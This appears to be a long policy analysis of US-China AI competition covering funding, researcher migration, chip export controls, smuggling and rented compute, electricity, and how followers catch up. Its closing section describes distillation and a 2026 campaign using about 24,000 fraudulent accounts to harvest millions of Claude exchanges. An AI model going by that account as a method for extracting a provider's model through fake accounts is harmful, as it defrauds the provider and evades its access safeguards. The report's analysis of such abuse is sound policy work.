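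In a financial crash, the biggest technology companies could use profits from areas such as advertising and cloud computing to keep building data centres for longer than a company that relies on investors. Existing data centres would keep running, although their chips would gradually become outdated. Start-ups working on alternatives to LLMs might suffer most, because they depend on many of the same investors and have little revenue. Public funding could keep some of that research going, but it couldn't replace private spending on scaling, since NSF's entire 2026 budget was little more than 1 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend.

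China has some protection, because its guidance funds don't have to follow share prices. But Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in January 2026, and Alibaba pays for its AI out of its other businesses. If investors everywhere lost faith in LLMs, Chinese companies would have trouble raising money too. The American lead would be in most danger if investors lost faith while LLMs were still improving, because the Chinese state could keep funding LLMs after American investors had given up on them too soon.

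## Where AI researchers train, work and move

More of the world's top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports a September 2026 study by the think tank Carnegie China, which put China's share at 40.6 per cent in 2025 and the American share at 34.2 per cent. In 2022 the United States had led by 46.4 per cent to 27.1. The shares changed mainly because more Chinese graduates are staying in China. Most researchers who had already settled in the United States have not left.

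Where researchers come from, where they work and how many moved in the past year are separate facts, and a country can lead on one while trailing on another. A country gains researchers when it keeps its own graduates and when foreigners arrive, and it loses them when they leave or retire. Suppose one country has 100 top researchers and gains four a year, while another has 60 and gains 14. The first country's lead shrinks by ten each year, and after four years both have 116, even if nobody has moved between them.

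### What the conference counts show

The best-known data come from NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, which accepted about a fifth of submitted papers in 2019 and a quarter in 2022. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, sampled researchers with accepted papers and recorded where they had studied and where they worked. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. The table combines these results with two later counts. The 2025 figure for origin comes from The Economist, as reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

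| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree or early career in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Working in the United States (MacroPolo) | 59% | 42% | |
| Working in China (MacroPolo) | 11% | 28% | |
| Working in the United States (Carnegie China) | | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China (Carnegie China) | | 27.1% | 40.6% |

The two studies report different figures for 2022, so their data don't form a single series. But both show the American share falling by at least 12 percentage points in three years.

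NeurIPS accepted 87 per cent more papers in 2022 than in 2019, so the number of top authors at American institutions could grow even as their share fell. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the American number grew by about a third, while the number at Chinese institutions grew almost fivefold.

In 2019, 31 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had first degrees from the United States and 27 per cent from China. By 2022 the shares were 37 per cent and 38 per cent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Multiplying these shares by the American share of all top researchers shows which groups account for the fall:

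| Origin of top researchers working in the United States | Share of all top researchers, 2019 | Share of all top researchers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| China | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| Other countries | 24.8% | 10.5% |
| Total | 59% | 42% |

Nearly all of the lost share came from people who had studied in neither the United States nor China. The 2019 sample had 675 people, so the sampling error is about three points, far less than the 14-point drop. The drop fits MacroPolo's finding that top researchers had become less mobile in general. For example, nearly all Indian researchers had gone abroad as of 2019, but a fifth worked in India in 2022. Americans debating AI talent mostly discuss China and seem to have missed this change.

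The number of top researchers with Chinese first degrees at American institutions kept pace with the growth of the conference, but the total number with Chinese first degrees grew much faster, so America's share of them fell. That share was 56 per cent in 2019 and, based on the figures above, only about 34 per cent in 2022.

MacroPolo found that the United States was still far ahead in 2022 among the most elite researchers, roughly the top 2 per cent. That may have changed too. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities lead Carnegie China's ranking of where elite researchers work. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) reports that the two universities had already published more NeurIPS papers than any other institution between 2021 and 2024.

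Counts of published papers probably understate American strength, because the leading American companies now keep much of their work secret. Stanford HAI finds that companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 but only six of the 100 from 2024. An OpenAI researcher who hasn't published since 2022 may be among the best in the world and still not appear in the data.

### Who stayed and who went back

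In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Carnegie researchers Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

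Losing 13 per cent in six years is not unusual. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) covers scientists in general, and its title states the result. But the study of 100 people doesn't cover students who never came, and Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States has become worse at attracting them.

A few departures can also have a disproportionate effect. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot made Kimi K3. He finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, and Apple wanted to hire him. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't try to start a company, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Given that ambition, an easier visa might not have kept him in the United States.

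Chinese companies have also hired directly from American laboratories. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, KrASIA reports, and Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's AI laboratory, Seed. Researchers like these know which experiments failed. Companies rarely publish that information, and it could save a competitor with few chips a good deal of compute. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of such moves. Nobody seems to have a reliable total, and famous researchers who move attract more attention than those who stay.

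### How Chinese DeepSeek's researchers are

DeepSeek shows what a team trained mostly in China can do. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, to trace the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 people whose affiliations it found, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

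In June 2026 the two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, adding the papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China.

DeepSeek's core researchers have had more contact with other countries. Only ten of the 31 who worked on all seven papers have careers recorded entirely in China. The 80 authors who have been at an American institution are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. So China can staff most of a frontier laboratory with people who never left, but DeepSeek has still benefited from foreign training.

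These figures are inexact because OpenAlex can mix up people who have the same name. It lists some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published accounts put his whole career in China. Mistakes like these would make the team look more international and more cited than it is. But someone who took a degree abroad without publishing a paper would look as if they had never left.

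### The fall in migration to the United States

Stanford HAI reports that migration of AI researchers and developers to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the latest year alone. The underlying figures are for net flow (arrivals minus departures), so the drop could come from fewer arrivals, more departures or both.

The 12-month rolling average of the net flow into the United States was 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. The two percentages imply that it was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024, so it rose for several years before it fell sharply. The use of a 12-month average suggests that the underlying counts are monthly. If they are, the United States gained about 310 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 a year at the peak.

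Both numbers are small next to the 220,520 AI authors and inventors already in the country. Even at the 2022 rate, migration would add less than 2 per cent a year to that total. A year or two of low migration would do little damage to the American workforce, but ten years of it would matter, especially if the people who didn't come were among the best.

The data can't show whether the United States or China is ahead because, as Stanford HAI notes, they cover talent outside China. The index's finding that the United States has more AI talent than any other country therefore leaves China out of the comparison. The data come from Zeki Data (2025), a private company that claims to track the top 800,000 people in AI, a much broader group than NeurIPS authors.

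### Visas, grants and travel limits

Foreign researchers usually join American laboratories either by coming to the United States as students and looking for a job after graduating, or by finding an employer to sponsor a visa while they work abroad.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Immigration officials later said it didn't apply to students already in the country who switched to an H-1B, so it mainly affected people hired from abroad. OpenAI can easily pay $100,000 to hire a researcher, but that is more than most universities pay a postdoctoral researcher in a year. The fee probably hurts academic laboratories and small start-ups most, and critics of LLMs hope to find alternatives to them there.

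Student visas matter more, since most Chinese researchers in America came as students. Since 2020 the United States has barred graduate students with ties to Chinese institutions that it links to China's military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, although Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Even threats that officials don't carry out can discourage applicants, who must plan five or six years ahead. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how proposed restrictions and slow visa renewals after 2018 left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

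Professors use research grants to pay doctoral students, so the fall in new NSF grants will probably mean fewer doctoral places for both Americans and foreigners.

To attract scientists, China has introduced a visa for them and offers generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But in 2025 newspapers reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI figures to avoid visiting the United States and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Such travel limits keep secrets and people in the country, but they might also discourage ambitious Chinese researchers abroad from returning.

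It is hard to tell how much effect these policies have had so far. China's recruitment of foreigners has clearly achieved little, since in 2025 there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one who had gone the other way. The timing suggests that recent American policies can't be the main cause of the decline. The American share of top researchers was already falling between 2019 and 2022, net migration began to drop after 2022, and the H-1B fee didn't exist for most of 2025.

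The consulting firm BCG reported in June 2026 that, despite tighter immigration policy, the United States was extending its lead in highly skilled workers and in people with doctorates, but not in AI. If visas were the main problem, other fields would presumably have suffered too. Better opportunities for AI researchers elsewhere are a likelier explanation. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that few people could work at the frontier in China five or ten years ago. Immigration restrictions still make things worse by giving people with good alternatives another reason to take them.

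### Many laboratories or a few

Gul argues that China's strength lies in the number of its laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, whereas dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. Some of these companies are unexpected, such as the food delivery company Meituan, which entered the field in June 2026. By the end of that month, its LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The phone maker Xiaomi had nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within a year of its first model. Customers there care about price as well as ability, so these usage figures don't show that either company is close to the frontier.

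The number of serious contenders is probably smaller than Gul suggests. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes a recruiter who estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can keep paying for heavy pre-training, the first stage of making an LLM. The other teams are giving up on it. A dozen is still more than the United States has at the frontier, and Chinese research is also somewhat less concentrated than American research, according to Stanford HAI's list of notable models from 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 38 of the 50 American models (76 per cent), while the three most productive Chinese organisations, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, made 19 of 30 (63 per cent).

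*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar difference in patents granted up to 2023. A few large companies dominate in the United States, while universities and state-owned companies play a larger role in China. Private Chinese companies are also more likely to cite patents from those public institutions than from each other, so ideas seem to travel from public research to industry. Chinese inventors rely more on recent American work than Americans do on recent Chinese work.

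A country with many laboratories is less vulnerable to the failure of any one of them. Whether it is also more likely to make a breakthrough depends on how much compute a breakthrough takes. If each of *n* laboratories has an independent chance *q* of making one in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 10 per cent, that chance is 27 per cent for three laboratories and 72 per cent for 12. But if a laboratory's chance is proportional to its compute, and the 12 have only as much compute in total as the three, each has a *q* of 2.5 per cent. Their combined chance is 26 per cent, slightly lower than that of the three.

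China's depth therefore helps it most with ideas that a small team can test with little computing power. For ideas that need an enormous training run, spreading scarce chips among a dozen companies is probably a disadvantage. Chinese companies reduce it by publishing much of their work and hiring from each other. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed in the past year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, where one now heads the team working on models that handle images as well as text.

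### Whether talent can make up for compute

China's lead in top researchers is too small to make up for a large shortage of chips. It has 1.19 times as many as the United States, according to Carnegie China's figures. AI Futures Project's estimates imply that research speed is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power between 0.32 and 0.47, so China's lead would make its research only 6 to 8 per cent faster. By the same estimates, five times the compute makes research about 90 per cent faster. China would need roughly four to seven times as many researchers as the United States to offset a fivefold US advantage in compute, or about twice as many to offset a twofold advantage.

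These rough estimates treat all top researchers as equal, but a few exceptional people can make a large difference if they find a method that does the same work with a tenth of the compute. Chinese laboratories have also done slightly better than expected given their chips. At Scott Alexander's rate, a fivefold disadvantage in compute should put them 8 to 17 months behind, but the gap is probably 6 to 8 months. Talent could account for some of the difference, but so could copying.

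AI that does research could quickly erase China's lead in the number of top researchers. China has about 41 for every 34 in the United States. If AI systems worked as well as human researchers, and each country ran them in proportion to its compute, the United States would have five AI researchers for every one in China. For every 34 American and 41 Chinese researchers, AI would then have to do the work of only about nine more people in the United States and two in China for the two workforces to be equal in size. That would add about a quarter to the American workforce. After that, compute would determine which country had more research labour.

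Before AI can replace researchers, it may make the best ones more valuable. Someone has to decide which approaches are worth trying, and a person with poor judgement could waste a lot of compute on a hopeless one. A country with plenty of chips and AI assistants would still want as many people with good judgement as it could get.

How soon AGI arrives also affects which talent policies matter. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish around 2032, which is too late to help if the decisive advances come in 2028. Researchers already in American laboratories could help immediately, and many of them are foreigners who want to stay. Giving them secure visas would cost the government very little and would be useful whether AGI is two years away or 20.

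## How far chips hold China back and copying makes up for it

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six to eight months behind. Chinese companies have kept the gap small by smuggling and renting American chips, by getting more out of each chip, and by learning from American models. In 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against the smuggling, renting and copying.

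### How an AI chip is made and where China is blocked

An AI chip starts as a design for a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can design the die itself, but China has trouble manufacturing it.

A factory prints the design onto a silicon wafer with light, which is called lithography. The smallest detail a machine can print in one exposure is about *k*λ/*NA*, where λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* is a factor that engineers have reduced to about 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an *NA* of 1.35, so they can print details of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with 13.5 nanometres and 0.33, get down to about 12. (Names such as "7-nanometre" are labels for generations of chips and don't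 measure anything on them.)

China can't buy EUV machines, so SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, has to make fine patterns with several DUV exposures, which is slower and causes more errors. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects the twofold difference to last until 2030.

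Defects limit how many dies work. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* with no defects is e^(−*DA*). With 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), 45 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 26 per cent of 665-square-millimetre ones. Huawei cut its logic dies from roughly the larger size to the smaller between its 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks it did so to make a larger share of them work.

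The finished die also needs memory that supplies data fast enough to avoid delaying its calculations. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic die. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. China's own HBM is about two generations behind, and its main producer, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce it.

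The table shows Epoch AI's median estimates of where Huawei will get the memory for about 1.5 million chips in 2026. Chinese-made HBM is enough for fewer than a sixth of those chips.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
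| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The evidence suggests that memory limited China's AI chip production more than logic dies did, at least in 2025. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of high-bandwidth memory. But TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Chan told Congress that China's main bottleneck was making advanced logic dies, not memory, and that could turn out to be right once Huawei has used up the TSMC dies.

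### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further and banned sales to China of advanced chipmaking tools and any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that complied with the rules, and DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on one of them, the H800. The US government tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024.

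In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in December it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

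The sales mostly didn't happen. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the shipments as held up by unresolved regulatory questions while Beijing promoted Chinese hardware. In May 2026 Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast. China had also refused some earlier Nvidia chips. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones, since Chinese companies badly need compute.

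The most important recent change is to the rules on renting chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, because the law covered chip sales but not remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The Commerce Department then acted on its own, with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

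*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, and formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

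"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. A provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among data centres that it runs as one system.

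Small, separate sites could still serve customers because each request to a finished model needs only a few chips. This may be partly why the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train models at home and run them overseas. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the firm has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the rule has delayed or cancelled.

### Smuggled and rented chips

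Smuggling has supplied a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in chips with the processing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 and its share of a server use about 1.3 kilowatts, so that would be over a million H100s, above Epoch AI's median but within its range.

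American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, a case Anthropic cites as evidence of smuggling. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six.

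Enforcement has been uneven. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are asking for records of a Singapore case involving the diversion of Nvidia chips, to find out whether officials mishandled it.

Much less is known about how much computing power China rents. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the total to between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents, because cloud providers don't publish the figure.

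### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China made itself. The estimate comes largely from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

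Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower figure, with Chinese companies owning just over 5 per cent of the compute sold by the end of 2025. Smuggling probably explains most of the difference, since smuggled chips are hard to assign to an owner.

Chinese statistics offer a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that China has about two million H100-equivalents. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), China reported 788 exaflops of AI compute in June 2025, and the research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of that year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so IDC's figure is just over a million H100-equivalents. Official statistics presumably leave out smuggled chips, and adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for those brings the total to 1.7 million. However, the Federal Reserve (2026)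 warns that some data on Chinese computing clusters cover only verified systems and should be treated as lower bounds.

These figures count chips by location or owner, but a company can train a model on rented chips. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, eight times China's two million. If Chinese companies rent 670,000 of those 16 million, the American lead in compute in use falls to less than six to one. If they rented nine million, they would have more compute than the Americans, which is very hard to believe given how much they complain of shortages.

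McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, including in its technical paper on V3.2. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China would be "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards making its own chips. Executives who want more chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but doing so would also make them look weak to investors.

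### Huawei's 4 per cent and America's 11 to one

Anthropic's *2028* says Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures match McGuire's high-output scenario, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Anthropic chose this scenario over McGuire's median one, which is less favourable to Huawei, with half as many chips and under 3 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

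The 2026 figure has held up well. Epoch AI more recently estimated that Huawei's 1.5 million chips will provide 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million will provide 23 million. Huawei's total would then be 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most about 6 per cent if Epoch AI's uncertain inputs all favour Huawei.

The 2027 figure depends on memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Smuggled HBM or slower memory would raise that share, so 2 per cent is plausible. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so it can produce about 200 times as much compute. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but its compute per gigabyte rises to nine times Huawei's, so it can still produce about 100 times as much compute.

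When a model generates text, its speed often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. Even with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's share in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent by that measure, compared with 1 per cent by processing power. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers get less of the advertised performance.

The comparison also leaves out every chipmaker except Huawei and Nvidia. Huawei had only about half of the sales of Chinese-made AI chips in 2025, and Google and Amazon also make chips. When asked about Chinese production, an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to "yield and scale competitive AI systems is a fact". But Nvidia would like to sell to China, so it benefits if Americans believe the controls are pointless.

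The study that Anthropic cites for an 11-to-one American advantage assumes tighter restrictions. The current ratio is about 72 to 10, or seven to one. If no one had smuggled chips into China, China's share would be a third smaller and the ratio would be almost exactly 11 to one, but tighter rules can't remove the chips already there.

New chips are a fairer test. If the United States gets 78 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have about 18 million H100-equivalents, before counting chips from Google and Amazon. If Huawei still makes half of China's AI chips, Chinese companies would get about 1.8 million from domestic producers, a ratio of ten to one. So 11 to one is a reasonable estimate of what the United States could achieve if it stopped nearly all smuggling and renting. The Institute for Progress's estimate for new compute in 2026, also without smuggling, is much higher at 31 to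 one, so the ratio depends heavily on how many chips China is expected to make.

### Whether the controls make China stronger

Critics of the controls argue that they have forced China to develop its own chips, which it should have been doing anyway. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese producers had 41 per cent. Chan says the controls also push Chinese AI companies to work closely with Chinese chipmakers, which helps both improve.

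The chip controls have also made efficiency more valuable. DeepSeek developed a way for a model to attend to only part of a long text, which reduces the computing and memory needed, and Z.ai adopted it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them efficiently.

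Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers copied LLM software projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and by 0.012 per American project. The difference is small, about one extra copy per Chinese project every eight weeks, and other events around the same dates could have caused some of it.

Chinese companies are also beginning to train models on Chinese chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. If those chips are as powerful as Huawei's average chip of 2026, together they equal about 30,000 Nvidia H100s. But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei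 chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

Defenders of the export controls reply that China's campaign to make its own chips began before the controls did. In 2014, Beijing set out to become a leader in every major part of the industry by 2030. The Institute for Progress also argues that selling American chips to China would barely slow Huawei down, because Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make, not by demand. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for Chinese producers whatever the United States does.

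The controls have probably sped up Chinese chipmaking, but so far they have deprived China of far more compute than they have prompted it to make. More efficient training does little to close the gap. A published method that halves the compute needed to train a model helps American companies as much as Chinese ones, so it leaves a seven-to-one ratio unchanged. A method helps China more if Chinese companies keep it secret or if it suits weak chips particularly well.

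### When China could supply itself

Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency seem to contradict each other. The table includes figures from the consultancy TrendForce, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, and from the investment research firm Bernstein, reported by Forkast. The most optimistic forecast for China comes from *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum discussion of a Huawei paper.

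| Date | Forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chinese suppliers have about half of China's high-end AI chip market | TrendForce |
| 2027 | Chinese suppliers have 55 per cent | Bernstein |
| 2028 | China can make more AI chips than it needs | Bernstein |
| 2030 | Huawei makes 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output, if its memory supply grows very fast | Epoch AI |
| After 2030 | China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute | A forum contributor |
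| 2037 or later | China makes 5-nanometre chips on its own EUV machines on a large scale | AI Futures Project |

Much of the disagreement is about what self-sufficiency means. Bernstein compares Chinese production with what Chinese customers would buy, and those customers have much less money than American companies. China could meet all of that demand in 2028 and still have a small fraction of America's compute. Making all its own chips would protect China from export controls, but wouldn't necessarily make it competitive at the frontier.

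Under all of these forecasts, China will have too few chips of its own to match the United States if AGI arrives before 2030. If AGI arrives in the late 2030s, the export controls meant to hold China back may instead have helped it become a competitor.

### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but needs more of it for the same amount of computing. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The largest American data centre, Colossus 2, has about 14 times the compute and uses 946 megawatts, or 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If each country gave the same share of its 2022 electricity to data centres like its own, China would have about a fifth less compute than the United States. China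 has added a lot of generating capacity since then and may have closed that gap.

China has electricity to spare for AI today but lacks the chips to use it. Even if all of its two million H100-equivalents were as inefficient as Horinger's, running them day and night for a year would use about 37 terawatt-hours, or 0.4 per cent of the electricity China generated in 2022.

The United States is closer to running short of power than of chips. At one kilowatt each, its about 14 million H100-equivalents would use nearly 3 per cent of its 2022 electricity. Doubling their number twice would raise that share above 10 per cent, unless newer chips used much less power. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and a data centre also needs a site where the local grid can supply it and residents will accept it.

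On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten US states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

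Forty local defeats won't stop the expansion, because developers can build in other towns or abroad, but they could slow it if opposition spreads to states with plenty of power. The forum contributor who thinks China may overtake the United States after 2030 expects the two main reasons to be American power shortages and Chinese EUV machines.

### How followers catch up cheaply

A follower can avoid much of the leader's spending because it already knows what works. If a laboratory tests 20 ideas at full scale and one succeeds, a rival that hears which one it was can skip the other 19. The rival can learn this from published papers or by hiring people who ran the experiments.

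Open-weight models save a follower even more, because it can start from a network someone else already paid to train. Jin and colleagues find that modified versions of open-weight models repeatedly match or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest improvements in small models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this mostly helps Chinese companies learn from each other, but Americans can learn from those models too.

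The leading American models are closed, so Chinese companies learn from them mainly through distillation. In its original form, distillation uses the probabilities that the stronger model, or teacher, gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives word *w* a probability of *q*(*w*) and the student gives it *p*(*w*), the training software adjusts the student to reduce the error

−Σ *q*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

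which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. This tells the student more than ordinary text does, because it also learns which other words would have been reasonable. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom reveal all these probabilities, so a rival usually has to collect the teacher's answers and train on them as if people had written them.

The most valuable answers today are long records of a model at work. 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay by the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng, gives the example of a difficult software task, where the final code is worth less than the record of how a strong model read the project, found the fault, ran tests and changed its plan when they failed. Producing such records through a model's own trial and error takes a lot of compute, which Chinese companies lack.

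### The accusations and countermeasures of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic said that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic reported a larger campaign in September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar ones. Anthropic calls the practice industrial espionage.

If each of the sixteen million exchanges contained 2,000 word fragments (a guess), the total would be 32 billion fragments, well under 1 per cent of the trillions a company needs to train a frontier model from scratch. The Chinese companies must therefore have done the first stage of training without Claude. The exchanges could still have been very useful in the later stages, where a small amount of good data has a large effect.

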